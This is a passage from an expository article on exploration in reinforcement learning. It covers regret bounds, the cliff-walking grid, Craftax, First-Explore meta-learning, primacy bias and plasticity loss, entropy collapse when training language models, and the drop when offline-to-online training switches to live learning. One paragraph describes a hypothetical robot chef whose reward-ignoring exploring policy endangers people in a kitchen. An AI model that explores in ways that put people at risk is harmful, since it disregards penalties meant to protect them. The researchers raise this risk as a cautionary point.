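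All these figures are worst-case guarantees with constants and logarithms left out, so they do not predict how long a particular agent will take to learn. The omitted factors can be enormous. The 2023 theorem, for example, multiplies $SAH^3K$ by the fifth power of a logarithm. If the unknown constant is 1 and the guarantee may fail 1% of the time, the proven limit in the example stays at or above the trivial limit of $HK$ for nearly a trillion episodes.

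Real tasks, however, are usually much easier than the worst case. Zhang and colleagues note that algorithms often do far better than their guarantees, and also prove tighter limits for easier tasks. When chance plays almost no part, regret is at most of the order $SAH^2$, however long the agent runs. In the example that is 160,000, equal to 8,000 completely wasted episodes, but after that regret practically stops growing.

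### Tasks without episodes

Some tasks never reset. A program that controls a building's temperature, for example, has to continue from whatever state its last mistake produced. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, March 2026) gives a lower bound on the regret, or lost reward, that algorithms incur on such tasks. A task's diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states furthest apart. For any algorithm, there is a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter at most $D$ in which regret after $T$ steps is at least $T/4$, for every $T$ up to $DSA/32$.

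This result has explicit constants. With 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 20, it covers only the first 250 steps, but increasing the diameter to 1,000 extends this to 12,500. A task in which the agent takes a long time to move between states is therefore slow to learn, even if it has few states.

The burn-in costs researchers could prove for these tasks were far larger. They depend on the bias span $h$, which is how much more total reward an agent can earn in the long run by starting in the best state instead of the worst. Before 2026, only one practical algorithm had the best long-run rate without being given $h$, and its burn-in cost was $h^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$. For $h = 20$ and the same numbers of states and actions, that is about $10^{105}$ steps. The new algorithm, FOCUS, reduces the burn-in cost to $h^2S^3A$, or 1.6 billion steps, and to 80 million if the designer can supply $h$.

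Two worlds with two states each show why knowing $h$ helps so much. In state 1, the agent can stay and get a reward of 0.5 per step, or try to leave, which gives no reward and succeeds with probability $1/B$. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step. In one world the agent can stay in state 2 for good, while in the other it returns to state 1 after a single reward. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it has reached state 2 and tried to stay there.

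If $B$ is 100, the agent needs about 100 attempts to leave and falls about 50 behind a baseline policy that stays in state 1. If it can then remain in state 2, it gains 0.5 on the baseline with every step and breaks even around step 200. If it cannot, it never recovers the 50. An agent whose designer knows that $h$ is at most 0.5 can rule out that it can remain in state 2, since that would be worth far more than 0.5, and so it can skip the search. Zamir and colleagues prove that an algorithm without this knowledge must either search and accept this loss or risk a loss that grows in proportion to time.

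A large number of states is a separate obstacle. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (Ji and Li, 2023) gives the example of tic-tac-toe on a 5 by 5 board. Each square can be empty or hold either mark, so there are $3^{25}$ positions, or about 850 billion, although a game lasts at most 25 moves. For tasks without resets in which later rewards count for less, the paper's method reduces the burn-in time from a multiple of $S^3$ to a multiple of $S$, where $S$ is the number of states. However, the burn-in time then grows with the 13th power of the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, rather than the fourth power as in the earlier method. This tradeoff shortens the burn-in for tic-tac-toe but would lengthen it in the example with 100 states.

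Even an amount of exploration proportional to $S$ is too much if the agent has to visit 850 billion positions separately. Practical agents therefore use a neural network to carry over what they learn in one state to similar ones. They can learn much faster this way, but the guarantees above, which treat each state on its own, no longer apply.

### Losses after the agent knows the best route

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* has a well-known example of exploration that still reduces reward long after it has stopped being useful. An agent must get from the bottom left corner of a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns to the bottom right. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. (In many real tasks, a fall would be final.) The shortest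 route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps.

Q-learning finds this route. But with a fixed ε of 0.1, the agent makes one move in ten at random, choosing among the four directions with equal probability. On 11 of the 13 steps, one direction leads over the edge, so the chance of a fall is 2.5% on each of these steps and about 24% per crossing. Falls reduce the agent's total reward by about 32 per completed trip, more than twice the reduction from the route itself. The agent learns nothing from these falls because it already knows about the cliff.

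Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, collects more reward than Q-learning while exploring in this example. Q-learning values a state as if the agent will always take the best action from there on. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even when that action is random, so its estimates for squares near the edge account for falls. It therefore learns a longer route further from the cliff. The route along the edge would be better if the agent stopped exploring, so the best route depends on how often the agent acts at random.

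An exploration schedule lowers ε over time, which reduces these losses. Suppose the agent keeps ε at 0.1 for its first 1,000 trips and then sets it to 100 divided by the trip number, so that ε reaches 0.01 at trip 10,000. Over all 10,000 trips along the edge, falls reduce its total reward by about 100,000, compared with about 320,000 if ε stayed at 0.1. As ε approaches zero, both Q-learning and Sarsa settle on the shortest route.

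A schedule can also lower ε before the agent has found the best route, and the agent may then keep a worse one for a very long time. The right speed depends on how hard the task is, which the designer seldom knows beforehand. In the chain of 20 choices, no ordinary schedule would help, because random moves almost never reach the chest at any ε. Optimism and Thompson sampling need no separate schedule, because they reduce exploration separately for each action. The agent can give up the cliff edge while it keeps testing untried routes. If the environment may change, however, the agent has to keep exploring a little, whatever method it uses.

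### A long game learned from scratch

Craftax, a game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built to test learning agents, combines most of these difficulties. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and armour, learns spells and descends through a dungeon to a final boss. An episode can last 100,000 steps. In each episode, the agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of 67 achievements.

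Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained an agent on the game from scratch, with no human examples, for 20 billion steps. The agent reached the sixth level of the dungeon and scored 162, which is 71% of the maximum. To measure how far an agent gets by chance, Cornelisse also ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It placed a stone in about 1% of the episodes, entered the dungeon in 0.4%, and never earned 53 of the 67 achievements.

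The training method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), has no mechanism designed for deep exploration. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The game's intermediate rewards partly compensate for the lack of such a mechanism. An agent that has learned to collect wood will often have the chance to make a wooden tool, which lets it reach new materials. If the chain of 20 choices paid a small reward for each correct move, an agent could likewise learn it one move at a time, in tens of episodes instead of a million.

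Even with intermediate rewards, some actions help only much later. Making armour early on leaves the player exposed to monsters, and the armour becomes useful only in the dungeon. When a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of many thousands of earlier actions helped to bring it about. Cornelisse names this problem, known as credit assignment, and the need to plan far ahead as the two main reasons Craftax is hard. On a simpler version of the game, Matthews and colleagues found that PPO averaged 90% of the best possible reward after one billion steps. Cornelisse's agent needed 20 times as many steps to reach 71% on the full version.

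People need far less practice than the agent. According to the Craftax project's website, one of the game's creators, who knew its rules thoroughly, took about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time. Even at ten actions a second, that is 180,000 actions. The agent trained for 20 billion steps, about 110,000 times as many. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would need 63 years to match that. A simulator can run many copies of the game at once, and the agent's early failures use up only computing time.

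## Whether early losses lead to better performance later

In the six-option example, the agent that ran longer trials fell further behind at first but earned more in the long run. This might suggest that agents that lose more early generally become more capable. The best evidence for this comes from tasks in which an agent has to give up reward in its first attempts to do well in later ones.

### Agents that learn not to explore

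*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) studies meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. After training, the agent's neural network stays fixed, and the agent adapts by remembering its earlier episodes on the new task. Many such methods train a single policy to maximise total reward over all the episodes. Norman and Clune show that this can teach the agent never to explore, although in principle it should teach the agent to explore exactly as much as is worthwhile.

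One of their tasks is a bandit problem with ten options and 100 rounds. The first option always pays 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine vary from one bandit to the next around a mean of 0, so most of them are worse than the first, but the best of the nine is usually much better. A good agent would try the unknown options and then stay with the best. Training goes wrong in four steps:

1. A new agent acts almost at random, so even when it finds a good option it does not reliably go back to it.
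2. Trying unknown options therefore lowers its total reward.
3. Training makes actions that lower total reward less likely, so the agent learns to avoid unknown options.
4. Because it avoids them, it never gets the practice it would need to learn to use what exploration finds.

A second task shows how reliable the agent has to be before exploration pays. It takes place in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, where eight hidden objects have values spread evenly between −4 and 2. The agent gets ten episodes of nine steps in the same room. Stepping on an unknown object costs 1 on average. One object in three has a positive value, and those are worth 1 on average, so the option of returning to an object if it proved good brings in 1/3 per later episode. With $n$ later episodes, exploring pays only if

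$$-1 + \frac{n}{3} > 0$$

which means more than three successful returns. Since at most nine episodes are left, an agent that makes good use of its discoveries less than a third of the time earns more by standing still.

First-Explore, the proposed remedy, trains two policies. The exploiting policy tries to get the highest reward in a single episode, using the memory of earlier exploration. The exploring policy gets credit when adding its episode to that memory lets the exploiting policy beat its previous best, whatever reward the exploring episode itself earned. This keeps the agent from learning that exploration is bad just because it exploits poorly early in training. After training, Norman and Clune test how many exploring episodes give the highest total reward, and the agent then explores for that many episodes and exploits for the rest. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement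 Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) had already used one policy for an exploration episode and another for the episodes after it.

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with three methods that train one policy on total reward. RL² gives a standard agent a memory that lasts across episodes, VariBAD adds an estimate of which task the agent is facing, and HyperX adds a novelty bonus that shrinks to zero during training. The table gives average total rewards.

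| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, known option pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, known option pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Dark room, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Dark room, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the first bandit, four of the five RL² agents learned to take the known option every time and so earned exactly 50. First-Explore earned close to nothing for about ten rounds and close to the maximum after that. It was about 5 behind the known option after those ten rounds and caught up about six rounds later. It also beat Thompson sampling, which earned 123.3, and an upper-confidence-bound method, which earned 116.8.

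In the dark room with traps, a larger early sacrifice led to a better result. RL² and VariBAD agents hardly moved, while First-Explore explored for two episodes, then exploited, and earned 2.0 in total over the ten episodes. A perfect agent that explored for only one episode would earn 1.78. It would check nine squares in that episode and find 8/9 of an object on average, and each object is worth $-1 + 9/3 = 2$ over the ten episodes.

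The maze has three goals, which the agent can see from a distance, but it can reach only one per episode. Each goal has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1, so a first visit averages −0.4. If the goal gave 1, the agent can return to it, which adds 0.3 on average in each later episode. With four episodes, trying a new goal is therefore worth 0.5 in the first, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. The best possible average total is 0.64. RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin on the spot and scored exactly zero.

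The other methods came closer to First-Explore when exploring did not require giving up reward early. RL² collected twice as much reward in the bandit whose known option gave none, even though less reward was available there. In the dark room without traps, VariBAD came within 14% of First-Explore. More training did not close the gap in the room with traps, where HyperX agents trained ten times as long still learned to barely move.

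In these experiments, early losses helped only agents that could act on what they had found, so the results support a narrower claim than the general rule. An agent that acts at random in the room with traps loses 5.5 and gains nothing from the loss. HyperX agents moved more than RL² agents and lost more in the first episode, but they did not return to the treasures they had found, and they finished last of the trained agents. Thompson sampling came within 4% of First-Explore in the bandit without a separate exploring policy.

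First-Explore could also be dangerous outside a simulator, because the exploring policy ignores its own reward, so penalties have little effect on its behaviour. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people in the kitchen while trying a new recipe, even though its reward function penalises this. They suggest also training the exploring policy to avoid unsafe actions, but have not tested the idea.

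### When early experience does lasting damage

Early losses can also leave an agent less able to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) named this problem after the human tendency to give too much weight to first impressions. Many agents store their past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. The oldest steps stay there longest, so the agent trains on them most, although it collected them when it was least competent.

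In an extreme test, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience and updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone. It then trained normally for almost a million steps but never recovered.

A second experiment tested whether poor performance came from the data or from the network's ability to learn. An agent that updated its network nine times per step performed poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues then gave all the data it had collected to a new agent with a fresh network, which quickly came close to the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore gained useful experience through its losses, but its network could no longer learn from it.

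One remedy is to reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On 26 Atari video games, resets raised the typical score from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated robot tasks, they raised it from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Resets helped most when the agent updated its network many times per step. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled the first algorithm's performance on the robot tasks.

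A reset is an early loss taken for a later gain. The agent's performance collapses after each reset, then usually recovers within a few thousand steps because its data remain in the buffer. When the experimenters also emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly. Nikishin and colleagues note that even brief collapses may be unacceptable where regret matters, and *AltNet* (2025) likewise lists sharp drops as the main drawback of full resets. Keeping several networks and resetting one at a time can make these drops smaller.

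Researchers now usually treat primacy bias as one form of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms: units that stop responding to any input, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become too similar. These mechanisms do not always occur together, and the underlying cause is still unknown.

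*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measured plasticity directly by adding random offsets to a network's outputs at intervals during training and checking how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of updates. Plasticity fell most early in training. Resets improved results on the two harder of three simulated robot tasks, and their advantage grew as more noise was added to the agent's observations. On the easiest task, resets did not help, and noise sometimes preserved plasticity.

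In the hardest noisy settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates became unstable, which the deadly triad can cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite 2024 work that attributes primacy bias itself to such instability. At the start, an agent has tried few of the possible actions, so its estimates for the rest can grow without any data to correct them. Nikishin and colleagues saw a similar failure in a simulated walker, whose value estimates grew far too large and had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of further steps. An agent in this state can lose reward for as long as it runs and learn nothing from the losses.

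### What an early learning curve predicts

If early losses led reliably to later competence, a slow start would be a good sign. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how well early results predict later ones when language models learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They fitted the share of problems solved, $P$, to an S-shaped curve in the amount of computing, $C$:

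$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{P_{\max} - P_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $P_0$ is the starting score, $P_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve.

The forecasts were accurate for stable training methods. In one run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. But Khatri and colleagues generally left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, the least informative part of the curve, because including them made the fits less stable.

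Rankings can also reverse. Suppose two methods start at 0.30 with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs 4,000 hours to get halfway. At 1,000 hours the first leads by 0.40 to 0.36. The second catches up at 5,000 hours, and by 20,000 hours it leads by 0.55 to 0.49.

Khatri and colleagues found that allowing the model to write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its final score, as did training on larger batches of problems. The slow start itself did not raise the ceiling, the score at which performance levels off. When they reorganised the work so that processors spent less time idle, the model reached about the same ceiling sooner. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A slow start can therefore accompany a high ceiling, but it can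 also result from inefficient training.

Early results are more useful for predicting later performance if a similar system has already completed its training. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) follows six language-model systems through 17 rounds of feedback from physical tasks. The round in which a system reached 90% of its peak gain ranged from 7 to 17. A forecast for one of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol, combined results from its first five rounds with the full curve of a related system. This forecast missed the later scores by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.112 for one that repeated the last known score.

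Final performance is easier to predict from early training in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), measurements from a single pass through the data explained about 94% of the variation in the final accuracy of image classifiers. A reinforcement learning agent's behaviour affects which data it collects next, so small early differences have more opportunity to grow.

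### How language models lose variety

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. For problems with answers that a program can check, a common training method has the model write several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The model explores only by varying its answers. Researchers measure that variety by entropy:

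$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain to choose one token and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Training tends to reduce entropy, even among correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 60% of the time and by another 5% of the time, and fails 35% of the time. Both methods earn the same reward, but the common one appears 12 times as often in the samples and so receives 12 times as much reinforcement. In the simplest kind of model, with one adjustable number for each outcome, the first update makes the rarer method slightly less likely, because the common method's probability rises by more than the probability of failure falls.

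Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general pattern. Write $A(a)$ for how far a token's reward exceeds the average and $L(a)$ for how far the logarithm of its probability exceeds the average. Under a simplifying assumption, the expected change in entropy after an update is proportional to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big]$$

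Entropy therefore falls when the tokens the model already favours also earn the most reward, as they usually do after good pretraining. If it falls so far that the model almost stops trying alternatives, researchers call this entropy collapse. In a run logged in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps.

How fast entropy falls depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, training with GRPO, a widely used method that updates the model several times on each batch of answers, reduced the model's entropy by nearly 90%. RLOO, which uses each batch only once, reduced it considerably less.

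GRPO also stops pushing a token's probability further once it falls below 0.8 or rises above 1.2 times its old value. A variant called DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. But common training software rounds the logarithms of the probabilities to 16 bits, which makes tokens hit the upper limit too soon. When Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy rose in a task where it had previously collapsed. Some reported collapses may therefore come from rounding errors rather than the learning method.

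They also designed REPO, a method that gives more weight to rare correct answers and penalises rare mistakes less. It strengthens this adjustment when entropy falls below its starting level and weakens it when entropy rises above it. REPO scored higher than GRPO on a test of tool use and on competition mathematics. Models that kept more entropy throughout training tended to be more accurate, but differences in entropy that arose only in the last steps hardly mattered.

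The clearest evidence that preserving exploration helps later learning comes from training the same model on two tasks in turn. Models trained with GRPO on mathematics then did poorly on tool use, and those trained on tool use first did poorly on mathematics. Models trained with REPO or DAPO kept enough variety to explore the second task.

But more entropy is not always better. DAPO's entropy sometimes rose out of control. The highest tool-use scores in the study, 79% on the normal tasks and 71% on the hard ones, came from RLOO with the corrected arithmetic and no added method for preserving entropy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed entropy bonus is not enough to prevent collapse. It describes an alternative, similar to the upper confidence bound in bandit problems, that gives a bonus to final answers the model has rarely produced.

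*Long-MDR* (2026) advises against using an entropy bonus from the start, because early training already contains plenty of exploration and the bonus can keep a model from using successful behaviour it has just found. Its method intervenes only when entropy keeps falling while reward has stopped rising. It then returns to a copy of the model saved before entropy collapsed and continues training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Within a single answer, however, variety helps most near the beginning, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that forcing it later tends to make answers worse.

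### Problems too hard to learn from

Exploration by varying answers also fails when a problem is too hard. If every answer in a group is wrong, every answer scores the average, so training doesn't make any of them more or less likely. The same happens when the model always solves a problem. With 16 answers per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one success in about 15% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, this falls to 1.6%. The model can fail thousands of times without learning anything, like the random agent that almost never reaches the chest in the chain of 20 choices.

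Khatri and colleagues raised their model's performance ceiling by leaving out groups of answers that all scored the same, and raised it again by permanently dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. These changes shifted training toward problems of intermediate difficulty, but they do not help with problems the model never solves.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, link this difficulty to primacy bias, treating pretraining as the early experience. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some of which appeared much more often than others, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of images that the network could classify correctly in several attempts, but not when the network started from random weights. The more uneven the digit frequencies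 in the first training, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training on a mixture mostly improved its results on easy problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts, before and after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
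|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

The model trained only on hard problems made little visible progress on them, but it was the only one to solve a wider range of problems than the original model on any test. It gained only 1.1 and 0.2 percentage points on two tests and fell slightly behind on the third.

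When Nguyen and colleagues extended this training to 2,048 steps, the model steadily solved more of the problems that the original had never solved. It also forgot how to solve easier ones, and the overall range of problems it could solve shrank. This forgetting may explain why other researchers found that long training widens a model's abilities on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has few easy successes to forget. The model did lose some abilities as it gained new ones, but these losses grew throughout training rather than occurring only at the start.

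### Exploring within one conversation

A language model can also learn during a conversation, without any change to its network, by reading the results of its earlier choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this ability in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). According to *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, the models in that study did not explore reliably without substantial help.

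Ordinary reinforcement training does not seem to solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to play Minesweeper, in which a player must infer which covered squares hide mines. After training with RLOO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, the model won 48.8% of games on the first attempt and 51.6% within three attempts. It won only about one in 18 of the games it had first lost when given two more tries.

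The LaMer method trains a model on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong and reads this before it tries again. Success in the next attempt also counts towards the reward for the current one, with a weight of 0.6, so the model is rewarded for a failed attempt that helps it succeed later. LaMer improved success rates over ordinary reinforcement training by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Both kinds of training used the same number of attempts per update. The model trained with LaMer also kept more variety in its moves.

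Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, adapted a language model with 3 billion parameters to bandit problems and trained it only to maximise reward, with no bonus for exploring. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect knowledge, it scored 0.70 with three options whose success rates stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. Thompson sampling scored 0.61. When the success rates changed after every episode, so that what the model had learned was no longer useful, it scored 0.04, about the same as random choice. It also did no better than chance with a memory of only 32 tokens.

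Both methods train one policy on total reward, the same approach that led Norman and Clune's agents to stop exploring. They probably escape the four-step loop for different reasons. Rentschler and Roberts trained their model on records of random actions, so its data included the results of exploring even before it could use them. Jiang and colleagues started from a pretrained model that could already use some of what it found. Their tasks also offered no safe reward for doing nothing, so the model had little to gain by avoiding risks.

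### When an early loss is worth taking

A simple inequality brings these cases together. Suppose exploration costs $c$ in lost reward and has a probability $p$ of finding something that earns $g$ more per round. If $m$ rounds remain and the agent makes use of the discovery in a share $r$ of them, exploration pays on average when

$$p\,r\,g\,m > c$$

In the dark room with traps, $p$ is 1/3, $g$ and $c$ are both 1, and $m$ is at most 9, so $r$ must exceed 1/3. An untrained agent's $r$ is too low, and so may be the $r$ of an agent whose network has lost its plasticity. $m$ is small if the operator soon retires the agent or the environment changes. When losses come from unstable estimates, or from random moves off a cliff that the agent already knows about, $p$ is almost zero, and the agent learns no more from a large loss than from a small one.

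An early loss is also wasteful if the agent could get the same information while losing less. Varied cases may provide that information with no loss, as in the contextual bandits where greedy choice works well, or a simulator may provide it with little loss. The inequality also covers only averages and assumes that the agent can carry on after the loss, so it is unreliable where one mistake can destroy a robot or injure a patient.

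The second experiment of Nikishin and colleagues suggests that training a new network on the data an agent has collected can help explain why the agent is losing reward. If the new network does much better, the agent has already gathered enough information, and further exploration would only add to the losses. If it does no better, the data may lack the information it needs, and more exploration may be worth the lost reward. The same test can help when a pretrained agent gets worse after live learning begins.

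## Pretraining, and the drop when live learning begins

An agent can make many of its early mistakes before anyone depends on it. It can practise in a simulator, copy someone who already does the job well, let a working policy handle the first part of each task, or learn from records of past decisions. These methods reduce losses during deployment, but they don't teach the agent everything. When live learning begins, a pretrained agent often gets worse before it gets better, and some never recover.

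### Practising in a simulator

Early failures do little harm in a simulator, a program that imitates the environment, as with Craftax, but it is hard to write one that is accurate enough. Engineers know the physics of a robot arm well, but much less about how shoppers respond to a price. An agent can also come to rely on the simulator's errors. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, the agent may learn a way of walking that needs the extra grip. To guard against this, engineers often vary friction, weights and delays at random during training, hoping that the ranges include the real values. The agent still has to learn live whatever the simulator leaves out.

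When no simulator exists, an agent can build a rough one from recorded data. HiP3, a method from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and keeps the five most accurate. The networks also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The agent practises in this simulator and learns a range of policies, from the most optimistic, which seek the highest predicted reward, to the most pessimistic, which stay where the predictions are most certain.

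Whether pessimistic or optimistic policies work better depends on how closely the live task matches the recorded one. One experiment tested both kinds on two simulated robots, with random behaviour scored as 0 and expert behaviour as 100. After 100,000 steps of live learning on an unchanged task, the pessimistic policies averaged 86 and the optimistic ones 57. When the experimenters changed gravity, friction, noise and rewards, the pessimistic policies averaged 34 and the optimistic ones 68. A designer seldom knows beforehand how large the mismatch will be, so HiP3 keeps policies of both kinds and uses a contextual bandit algorithm to choose among them during live learning.

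### Copying demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict what a demonstrator did in each state. It needs recordings of competent behaviour, but no simulator and no rewards. The resulting policy can start out nearly as good as the demonstrator, which avoids most of the loss that an untrained policy would cause.

But small errors add up over a long task. If the copy makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one. A mistake can take the agent into a situation that no demonstration covers, because good demonstrators rarely get into trouble. The agent also doesn't learn what other actions are worth, so it has no basis for improving on the demonstrator. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) had to fit value estimates to the same recordings in a separate step before they could continue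 training cloned policies with reinforcement learning.

Language models get a similar start. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) on several thousand worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning, to avoid an unstable early phase. An earlier version trained without these examples learned to reason, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

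### Letting a guide act first

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an existing policy as a guide. At first the guide handles nearly the whole episode and the learner takes only the last steps. When the two together reach a set level of performance, the guide hands over a little earlier, and this continues until the learner handles the whole episode. (In a simpler variant, the moment of the handover varies at random.)

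The chain of 20 choices shows how much this can shorten learning. An agent that moves at random finds the treasure about once in a million episodes. If a guide makes the first 19 moves correctly, the learner has to guess only the last one, which takes two episodes on average. The guide then stops one move earlier, and the learner has to find only the 19th move because it already knows the 20th. At two episodes per move, it learns the whole route in about 40 episodes.

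The guide doesn't have to be very good, but it must reach places from which the learner can succeed. The learner finds out little about routes the guide never takes. Mistakes at the end of an episode can also do as much harm as mistakes at the beginning. For example, if the guide has a robot carry a glass across a room and the learner then has to put it down, the learner can still break it.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, compared their method with a guided learner that also started from a pretrained policy. The guided learner did as well as their method with a simulated robot hand, but much worse in mazes and in a simulated kitchen. The researchers suspect it did worse there because it discarded the value estimates from pretraining, which their method keeps.

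### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on records of states, actions and rewards. Unlike a cloned policy, the agent can improve on the behaviour in the records, for instance by combining the good first half of one run with the good second half of another. The records must cover good actions in the situations that matter, because the agent cannot learn the value of an action that isn't in them.

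The missing actions cause trouble even during pretraining. The network still produces a value for them, and some of these values are far too high. An agent that picks the highest estimate will favour such actions, and without live experience it never discovers the mistake. Many methods therefore make the agent pessimistic about actions outside the data. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds this penalty to its training objective, which it tries to make as small as possible:

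$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the recorded data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of actions the agent would take, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. Another method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), avoids the problem by learning values only for recorded actions.

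Pessimism is sensible while the agent cannot check its estimates, but it can itself cause losses once live learning begins.

### How the drop comes about

Offline-to-online learning trains an agent first on recorded data and then on live interaction. Performance often falls temporarily after the switch, which is called the transient drop. Suppose that in some state a familiar action leads to a total reward of 10, but pessimistic training has left the pretrained agent's estimate at 3. An unfamiliar action leads to a total reward of 6, which the agent estimates at 1.

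1. The agent starts well. It takes the familiar action, because 3 is more than 1, and earns 10.
2. It tries the unfamiliar action now and then, and the estimate for that action climbs towards 6.
3. When this estimate passes 3, the policy switches to the worse action and loses 4 on every visit.
4. The agent switches back only when live data have raised the estimate for the familiar action above that for the other.

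The estimate for the familiar action may also rise during the second step, so whether performance drops depends on which error the agent corrects first. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this process in a simulated robot that had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. After CQL pretraining, the robot's success rate fell when live learning began, then recovered while the value estimates rose to their true scale.

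Errors can also spread from one state to another through bootstrapping, in which the target for each estimate includes the agent's own estimate for the next step:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the agent would take there, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. That action often differs a little from anything in the records, so pessimistic training has given it a low value. If the true value is 10 but the estimate is 4, a perfectly successful step with no immediate reward gets a target of about 4. The agent then lowers its estimate for the step before, and so on back through the task. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral.

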